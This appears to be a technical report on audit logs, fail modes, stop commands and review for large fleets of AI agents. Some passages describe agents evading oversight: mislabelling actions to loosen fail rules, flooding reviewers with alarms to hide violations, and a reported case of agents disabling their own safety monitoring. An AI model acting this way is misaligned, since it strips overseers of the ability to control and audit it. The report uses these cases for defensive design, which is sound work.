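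Vault comes closest to the record-first rule, but it can count a write to a file as successful before the data is flushed to disk. Its rule makes a second audit log useful. If two logs fail independently and each is available 99.9% of the time, both are down together for less than three seconds a month. However, an auditor may have to combine the two logs to get a complete record.

Workflow engines, by contrast, store their progress so they can resume after a crash. LangGraph can save its state when a run ends, during the next step, or before the next step starts. Saving during the next step has been the default. If the model and the tool are separate steps, saving before the next step starts stores the model's request before the tool runs, which resembles an intent record. But the saved state contains no policy decision unless the developer adds one.

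Temporal, another workflow engine, is stricter. According to Arslan, such engines record each decision in a history before starting the activity it schedules. Temporal therefore cannot start new activities while its history is unavailable. Khan forced Temporal to replay a complete history and found that the action still happened only once. The history helps the engine recover, but Arslan notes that its designers did not build it for outsiders to verify.

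### Keeping the record on several machines

Replication can also make a record durable. The machine that receives the record can send it to others and wait until a *quorum*, usually a majority, holds it, instead of waiting for its own disk. With three machines, two are enough.

A majority is useful because any two majorities share at least one machine. If the leader fails, the other machines choose a new one by majority vote, and at least one of the voters has every acknowledged record. Raft, the method Khan used, prevents a machine without those records from winning the vote.

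If each machine is available for a fraction *a* of the time and they fail independently, at least two of three are available for a fraction

A = 3a² − 2a³

With *a* at 99.9%, the log is unavailable for about 8 seconds a month instead of 43 minutes. Replication can also reduce availability. If the log has only two machines and must wait for both, it is available *a*² of the time and down for about 86 minutes a month. It would lose fewer records than a single machine but stop the agents for twice as long.

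Khan tested SoundGate with three copies and compared it with the version that flushes to a local disk in groups:

| Callers | Releases per second, three copies | Median and p99 delay | Releases per second, local flush | Median and p99 delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,019 | 0.42 ms and 7.0 ms | 124 | 9.7 ms and 10.6 ms |
| 8 | 1,829 | 0.97 ms and 28.0 ms | 715 | 10.5 ms and 12.0 ms |
| 32 | 1,630 | 2.1 ms and 157.5 ms | 2,397 | 10.8 ms and 14.1 ms |

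With one caller, a typical release took 9.7 ms with a flush and 0.42 ms with three copies, which is 23 times as fast. But the three copies gave less protection than the flush. They were all on one computer, and the two followers kept theirs in memory, so a power cut could have erased every copy. With 32 callers, the replicated version also handled fewer releases than the flush version, and its slowest releases took about eleven times as long.

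A company that needs both kinds of protection can make each machine flush its copy before confirming it. The leader can flush while it waits for the followers, so if a flush takes F on each machine and the network round trip to the fastest follower takes R, the record is durable on two machines after about R + F. With a 4 ms flush and a 1 ms round trip, this takes about 5 ms, only 1 ms more than flushing on the leader alone.

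### Distance and shared failures

Machines in one building may all fail together if they lose a shared power supply or network switch, or if the building floods. Putting them further apart reduces these risks but lengthens every round trip. Khan simulated this by adding 10 ms to each round trip, roughly the delay between data centres on one continent. The median delay for one caller rose to 21.5 ms, and throughput fell to 26 releases a second.

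The 21.5 ms covers two round trips, one from the caller to the leader and one from the leader to a follower. An enforcement point in the same data centre as the leader would avoid most of the first round trip's delay. Even the full delay is small compared with the five or six seconds a coding agent's model takes for a typical step, provided the writer releases the chain's lock before waiting, as it should when waiting for a flush.

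Placing the machines far apart does not protect against software faults. The log loses its majority if all three install the same faulty update at once. If a tenth of each machine's downtime comes from causes that stop all three together, the log would be down for about 4.4 minutes a month instead of 8 seconds, almost entirely because of those shared causes. Updating one machine at a time may therefore improve availability more than adding a fourth machine.

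Planned work can also cause downtime. PayPal's gateway rejects requests whenever its policy service is down, so the company's engineers start a complete new set of servers before stopping the old ones. PayPal reports 99.999% availability for the gateway as a whole, or about 26 seconds of downtime a month. This suggests that a fail-closed check can be highly available, but the figure does not cover a log that every request must wait for.

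### What a failover can lose

When a leader fails, agents wait or get refusals until another machine takes over. Khan killed the leader of the three-copy cluster, and a new one appeared within 1.9 seconds. The new leader refused to repeat an action that the old one had released, and it accepted new actions normally. At 42 actions a second, about 80 calls would have arrived during the change. Khan ran this test only once, and verified the logic of SoundGate's gate but not the software that replicates it.

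Janus recovered faster but lost a record. In Janus, one process writes the log and a follower copies it byte for byte. Arslan killed the writer and promoted the follower, which accepted its first record 185 ms later. When Arslan killed the writer during a stream of writes, the promoted log was missing one acknowledged record in 40. Both processes ran on one computer, so the 185 ms includes no real network delay.

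The loss suggests that the writer acknowledged the record before the follower had it. The record may still have been on the writer's disk, but it was missing from the log that Janus continued to use. The promoted log still passed verification because a chain that has lost only its newest records remains valid.

Waiting for the follower before replying would have prevented this, but then a follower failure would also cause an outage. Three machines and a majority vote avoid that trade-off. With a pair, it is also hard to decide when to switch, because losing contact with the writer could mean that the writer has crashed or that only the network has failed. If both machines continued writing, the company would have two logs. Janus uses a lease, a temporary right to write, to shut out the old writer.

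A client can hide a short failover by retrying. Oathpost's client retries at most twice, pausing before each retry, but only if it could not connect or the decision point returned an error. It does not retry after a timeout, because the decision point may already have recorded the decision. An operator should check that the pauses outlast a failover.

### A setting for each type of action

A company can apply different rules to different tools. Shaw describes Tracekit, an audit system with a separate setting for each class of tool. If the service that signs its records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks tools in the "closed" class. It lets tools in the "open" class run, and the service later signs a record of the gap.

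Janus already sorts actions in a way that could guide such settings. Arslan labels each step as one that has no effect, can be reversed, can be compensated for by a second action, or is irreversible. Arslan then divides the irreversible actions into those that an outbox can hold until the record is ready and those that take effect immediately.

The table applies this to a customer service agent during an outage of 43 minutes:

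| Action | If the agent cannot do it | If it runs without an audit record | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a delivery date | The customer waits for an answer | Nobody can show who looked it up, which rarely matters | Fail-open, with a gap marker |
| Change the label on a support ticket | The ticket stays in the wrong queue | Staff can restore the old label if they notice the change | Fail-open, with a gap marker that includes both labels |
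| Pay a 450-dollar refund | The customer gets the money later | The company cannot show who authorised it | Fail-closed, or hold it until the log returns |

Suppose 90% of the 108,000 calls are simple reads, 9% are reversible changes and 1% are payments. These settings would stop 1,080 payments and let about 107,000 other calls continue. Each call that continued would leave a gap marker in a local file.

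An action can be unsafe even if it is labelled "read". In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes as actions that need authorisation. Reading a patient's file changes nothing, but the hospital may have to show who read it, so that read should fail closed. A request to an outside website should also fail closed if its address could contain private data.

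An emergency shutdown should run even without a record, because D is much larger than p × H in that case. If the local disk works, the system should write a gap marker before shutting down. The operator should keep the list of such exceptions short.

Holding a payment is often better than refusing it, because the agent does not have to request it again. But the payment may become unnecessary during the outage, for example if a member of staff has already paid the customer. When the log returns, the decision point should check every held payment again and discard those that are too old. Khan tested an expiry rule for a related case, in which calls wait for a person's approval. A separate program rejected any call still waiting after half a second, and a valid approval that arrived later could not reverse the rejection.

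Oathpost has a limited version of this approach. When Redis fails, the decision point has no count of how often an agent has repeated a call. It refuses calls from roles that are both enforcing and fail-closed. For other roles, it treats the counters as zero, makes a decision and records the affected rules as "not evaluated", so an auditor can at least see which checks it skipped. During Shaw's Redis crashes, 1,303 of 1,382 calls from the strict role got no decision, compared with 313 of 1,442 from the observing role.

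### Who may change the setting

An agent should not choose its own fail mode. In Janus, each plan declares each step's type of effect, so an agent could weaken the rule for a payment by labeling it "reversible". The company should therefore keep these labels in its list of approved tools, where the agent cannot edit them. Surapani and colleagues likewise treat the main agent as a planner whose proposals need checking.

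Oathpost lets a role be stricter than the organisation's default but never looser. This works well only if the default is strict. Oathpost's default is fail-open, but if an administrator changes it to fail-closed, no team can loosen the rule for its own agents.

The controls that PayPal's gateway has for spending limits and model access would also suit fail modes. Business units can change their own limits, but only within those that central administrators have locked. When a change needs approval, nobody may approve their own request, and the approval can be tied to the exact text the reviewer saw. The system records each policy change in the same transaction as the change.

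In Agent Mesh, by contrast, an environment variable overrides the configuration file, so anyone who can set that variable for a component can turn off its audit log. The component records this in its ordinary log when it starts, so an operator could set an alarm for that message.

The pressure to loosen the rule will be greatest during an outage, when agents are idle and customers are waiting. Oathpost's clients get their fail modes from the decision point and keep a copy, so an administrator may be unable to change them while the decision point is down. A company that wants an emergency override should build it beforehand. The override should need two people, cover only named tools, expire automatically and record its use in a different log, since the usual one is not working.

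## Overseeing many agents through one log

Operators will feel less pressure to loosen the rule if they know in advance how many agents their log can support. By the formula used earlier, N agents that pause for Z seconds between actions send at most about N / Z records a second, so ten thousand agents with five-second pauses would send at most about 2,000.

The table applies this to three rates from earlier tests. The last column uses a 24-second pause, about the pace of the coding agents that Zhu and colleagues observed.

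| Log | Records per second | Agents with 5 s pauses | Agents with 24 s pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oathpost, one chain (Shaw) | 77 | 385 | about 1,850 |
| Prototype with one flush per record (Beshane) | 243 | 1,215 | about 5,800 |
| SoundGate with group commit (Khan) | 11,984 | about 60,000 | about 288,000 |

The tests ran on different machines and stored different amounts of data per record, so the table shows scale and does not rank the designs.

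These figures are also upper limits, and agents would start queueing before a log reached them. The 58.5 decisions a second that Shaw's service sustained would support about 290 agents with five-second pauses, not 385. If 10,000 such agents shared the chain that stores 77 records a second, and their clients never timed out, each call would wait about 125 seconds. But Oathpost's client gives up after two seconds, so most calls would fail.

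### Long runs, parallel calls and bursts

A run can produce millions of records without exceeding the log's capacity. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, reports on a group of agents that built a web browser. According to the chief executive of Cursor, a coding company, they ran for a week without human intervention. If a hundred agents each acted every five seconds for a week, they would make about 12 million calls, or 20 a second, which a single Oathpost chain could record.

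Parallel tool calls raise the rate, because a model can request several actions in one turn. In Khan's customer service tests, about one tool-using turn in seven contained parallel calls. If each turn with parallel calls had three, tool-using turns would average 9/7 calls, and the 10,000 agents would produce about 2,570 records a second instead of 2,000.

Random bursts matter mainly for small fleets. If 10,000 agents act independently, the number of calls in a given second typically differs from the average of 2,000 by only about 45. With 300 agents, the average is 60, and about one second in 70 would have more than the 77 calls that Oathpost's chain can store.

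Agents that act at once cause much larger bursts. If a scheduled job starts 10,000 agents at nine o'clock and each makes a call immediately, a log that stores 77 records a second needs 130 seconds to clear the queue. A log that stores 243 a second needs 41 seconds, and one that stores 11,984 a second needs less than one second. Spreading the starts over a minute or two would prevent most of this queueing with almost no downside.

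### One busy agent

Before considering delays, an operator should check that the log can accept several writers at once. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a control layer that appends its records to a plain text file. With two simultaneous writers, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error, and with eight, 31.32% disappeared. The test also left 12 damaged lines, which the reading software skipped silently unless it counted them separately. A lock or a single writer prevents these failures, but then the agents have to queue.

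One agent can take up much of that queue. An agent might write a small program that calls a tool in a loop, without running the model between calls. If each decision takes 28 ms, as in Shaw's lightly loaded test, the loop would make about 35 calls a second, as many as nearly 180 agents that each pause five seconds between calls. If 300 of those slower agents already send 60 calls a second to the same chain, the loop raises total demand to about 95, and every agent's calls slow down.

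To reduce the load on the log, the system has to hold back excess calls before it starts to record them. A policy rule that denies repeated calls would not help, because Oathpost records denials too. In Shaw's load tests, calls that violated the policy took about as much server time as valid ones, 29.2 ms against 28.6 ms.

Each agent can have its own queue, with the writer taking one record from each queue in turn. In the example, the 300 agents would still get their 60 records a second, and the loop would get the remaining 17. Separate queues do not increase the total rate, and an agent that starts fifty helper agents would get fifty more queues. The operator should therefore assign queues by task or by the person responsible, not by agent.

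Another way is to limit how many requests the decision point accepts at once. Oathpost's limit is 64 per worker. When Shaw froze the database, Oathpost's time limits on queries and locks stopped working because the database enforces them. Requests piled up until they reached the limit of 64, and the decision point then refused new ones immediately. It kept answering health checks, the slowest in 235 ms.

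Oathpost's limit counts requests, not agents, so one agent with 64 parallel calls could still take every place. A limit per agent would prevent that. In either case, Oathpost writes no record of requests it turns away at the limit, so an investigator could not see what a misbehaving agent had attempted. The decision point could write one record per agent each minute, giving the number of that agent's calls it turned away.

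### When every agent retries at once

If 10,000 fail-closed agents each pause for five seconds between actions and their shared log fails, nearly all of them would be waiting for it within about five seconds. When the log returned, it might receive 10,000 requests at once instead of the usual 2,000 a second.

If about 10,000 requests arrived at once, a log that handles 3,000 a second would need more than three seconds to answer them all. Clients with a two-second limit would give up on about 4,000 requests, but the log might still process them. Shaw saw this on a small scale after database outages, when Oathpost recorded decisions for clients that had stopped waiting. Immediate retries would add to the load. With two retries per call, 2,000 calls a second can become 6,000 requests a second, so the overload could continue long after the fault had gone.

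Random pauses keep the agents from all retrying at once. If each client waits a random time between zero and five seconds before retrying, the 10,000 requests arrive at about 2,000 a second, which is the normal load. The average delay is 2.5 seconds. Oathpost's client already adds some randomness to its pauses, but the agent may request the action again after the client gives up.

Shaw's recovery times do not show whether this would be enough for a large fleet, because the load generator sent only 30 requests a second and never repeated one.

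Separate logs limit the damage more directly. Khan notes that runs in SoundGate share no state, so an operator can spread them across gates that do not need to coordinate. With ten gates, one failure would stop 1,000 agents instead of 10,000. If each gate is down for 43 minutes a month, each agent still loses 43 minutes. If those outages happen at different times, staff have to deal with about seven hours of them a month. Anything that covers several runs, such as a shared budget or a command to stop the whole fleet, also needs its own mechanism.

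### Stop commands

Khan tested six agent frameworks by cancelling a run while a tool was working. In all six, the tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation, though an operator who presses "stop" probably expects nothing more to happen.

The result depended on how the developer had written the tool, which an operator pressing a button to cancel it cannot see. In Python, tools that ran on a separate thread continued after the cancellation. Tools written as coroutines, which the program can interrupt when they pause, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even tools of this kind continued. The workflow engine Temporal stopped a tool that regularly reported its progress, but a tool that sent no reports completed its action.

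The record-first rule does not solve this problem, because a refund can satisfy the rule and still go out after the stop:

1. The decision point checks that no stop is in force.
2. It allows the refund and flushes the record.
3. The operator issues the stop.
4. The enforcement point receives the "allow" and sends the refund.

In Oathpost, the decision point checks its stop flags before it writes the record, so a stop issued during the write would come too late to affect the decision. The write took 232 ms on average at 100 requests a second.

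If agents start r actions a second, and g seconds pass between the last check for a stop and the start of the action, the number that can slip through is about

S = r × g

At 87.5 decisions a second and a delay of 232 ms, about 20 calls could run after the stop. If the decision point checks for a stop again just before it acknowledges the record, g is only the time from acknowledgement to release. If that time is 10 ms, a fleet making 2,000 calls a second could also run about 20 calls after the stop. If the calls wait half a second in an outbox after the acknowledgement, the number rises to 1,000.

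The enforcement point should therefore check again for a stop immediately before it releases the action. The check takes almost no time. In Khan's tests, SoundGate's core logic refused a call from a cancelled run in about 36 nanoseconds, not counting the time to send the request.

The stop takes longer to reach every enforcement point. If each one fetches the stop flag once a second, it receives a stop half a second late on average, and the fleet makes about 1,000 more calls. Sending the stop as a message is faster, but a message can get lost. The operator can do both, and configure each enforcement point to block all actions if it has not reached the stop service for two seconds. The fleet would then also stop if the stop service failed.

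No check can recall an action after releasing it. SoundGate discards a cancelled run's requests that are still waiting for approval, but Khan states that it cannot undo one it has released. If each action takes a second to complete, a fleet making 2,000 calls a second has about 2,000 in progress when the operator stops it. Only the services that received those calls might still be able to cancel them.

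SoundGate also cancels one run at a time. If a durable cancellation takes as long as a durable release, a single caller could cancel about 124 runs a second, so stopping 10,000 runs would take 81 seconds. The agents still running would make about 80,000 calls in that time. With 128 callers sharing flushes, stopping all the runs would take less than a second. A single flag for the whole fleet would be simpler, provided every enforcement point checks it.

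A stop can fail completely if it depends on the same system as the log. Oathpost keeps its stop flags in the same database as the audit records, and only its decision point reads the flags, so a new stop would not reach fail-open agents during a database outage. The operator needs another way to stop these agents, such as revoking the password or key they use for the payment system.

The log should also contain the stop and an entry for each action that an enforcement point discarded because of it. Without those entries, hundreds of allowed refunds with no outcome would look like the result of a crash.

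### Reconstructing what several agents did

An investigation often has to cover more than one agent. Nian and colleagues give an example in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party skill that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, an auditor can see who made the call but not who started the task or why B used that skill. If the two agents write to separate logs, the auditor may also not be able to tell which acted first.

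References between records can restore much of that order. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual IETF draft, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that users' software, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction. Each request carries a shared identifier and references to earlier events, so an auditor can connect the records later. The draft has separate record types for conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes. A delegation record would show that agent A gave B the task and what limits A set.

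Suppose three agents with separate logs deal with the same customer:

- Log A, record 812: agent A calculates a refund of 450 dollars.
- Log B, record 95: agent B pays 450 dollars, with a reference to record 812 in log A.
- Log C, record 40: agent C changes the customer's bank account number.

An investigator can be sure that record x came before record y if x is earlier in the same log, if y refers to x, or if a series of such steps leads from x to y. The calculation therefore came before the payment. Nothing connects record 40 to either of the others, so the investigator cannot tell from the logs whether the payment went to the old account or the new one.

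To prevent this, each record should refer to everything its action relied on. The customer database could store the identifier of the record that allowed the latest change to the account number. When agent B reads the number, the control layer would add that identifier to record 95. If record 95 refers to record 40, the payment used the new number.

This orders the records well enough to investigate a joint action, but it does not order every pair. Agents that share a budget, for example, would still need a shared log or a shared counter.

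References can also reveal missing records. If each reference includes the hash of the earlier record and a crash erases record 812 from log A, the reference in record 95 still shows that record 812 existed.

A component other than the agent should add the references, as with the log itself. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, outside services record each request as they receive it rather than relying on the agent's description. Their draft contains no measurements. An investigator would also need access to every log involved, which could be difficult if the logs belong to different companies.

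### How much of the log people can read

At 2,000 records a second, the log grows by about 173 million records a day. A person who spends 30 seconds on each record can review 960 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing them all would take 180,000 people.

Reading a random sample would not help much. If 1,000 of the day's actions broke the company's rules, one person reading 960 random records would have about a 1 in 180 chance of seeing even one of them.

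Reviewing only the important actions before they run would also take many people. If 1% of the calls are payments, or 20 a second, and each takes a person 30 seconds to review, 600 people would have to be reviewing payments at all times. The company would have to require approval for far fewer actions, such as payments above a certain amount.

Software therefore has to select which records people read. If it flags a fraction f of the records, the company needs about 180,000 × f reviewers. Flagging one record in 10,000 would require about 18 reviewers.

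Some rules are simple enough for software to check completely, such as a rule that every refund above 400 dollars needs approval. Nian and colleagues point out that such a check can also be inconclusive. If the records leave out the amount or the approval, nobody can tell whether the refund followed the rule, however many records there are. A company should therefore write its rules before it decides what to record.

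The checks should run as records arrive, because searching a large log later can be slow. In Jing's system, a search through 50,000 lines took 164 or 676 ms, depending on the type of query. At 2,000 records a second, a log reaches that size in 25 seconds. If search time grew in proportion to the log's size, one search through a full day's records would take between 9 and 39 minutes. A database with a suitable index would be much faster, but maintaining the index would add work to every write.

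Language models could review records that need more judgement, and leading AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. Jing's results are a reason for caution. Jing told three models to require explicit approval for dangerous operations, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, and repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49 to 71% of the time, depending on the model. They judged proposed actions from one general instruction, so a reviewer built specifically to check finished records might do better. An operator should test any such reviewer with known violations and repeat each test.

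Fixed rules worked better in Jing's tests, but they also refused legitimate work. The complete control layer, including a sandbox, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it denied 11.1% of harmless tasks. At that rate, a fleet making 2,000 harmless calls a second would get about 220 wrong refusals a second, far more than people could examine. Jing's benchmark had only 54 normal operations, so a real company's rate could be very different.

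People may also review less as they become used to agents. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of developers using Cursor who let agents save code changes without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Some may still review the code, but only after the agent has saved it.

### Review after the action

Nian and colleagues propose measuring how long after a violation somebody establishes that it happened. This delay determines how far a problem can spread. An agent that acts every five seconds makes 720 calls in an hour and 17,280 in a day. If a company reviews its records once a day, such an agent could send thousands of refunds to the wrong accounts before anybody notices.

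In Jing's design, the policy gate decides whether each action may run, and an independent auditor, also a program, later reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. A company could set the schedule by type of action, for example checking payments every minute and changes to support tickets once a day.

The agent must not be able to change the evidence that reviewers use. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This is a strong reason to keep the log out of the agents' reach. Jing puts the gate, the policy and the log where the agent has no write permission. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also separate the audit store from the agent, because an agent's own records would not convince an outsider.

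Even without write access, an agent could hide a violation by triggering too many alarms. With five-second pauses, it makes 960 calls in 80 minutes. If every call triggered an alarm, those 80 minutes could produce enough alarms to fill a reviewer's whole day. Software should group the alarms by agent and suspend any agent that triggers too many. The reviewer could then examine one case instead of 960 records.
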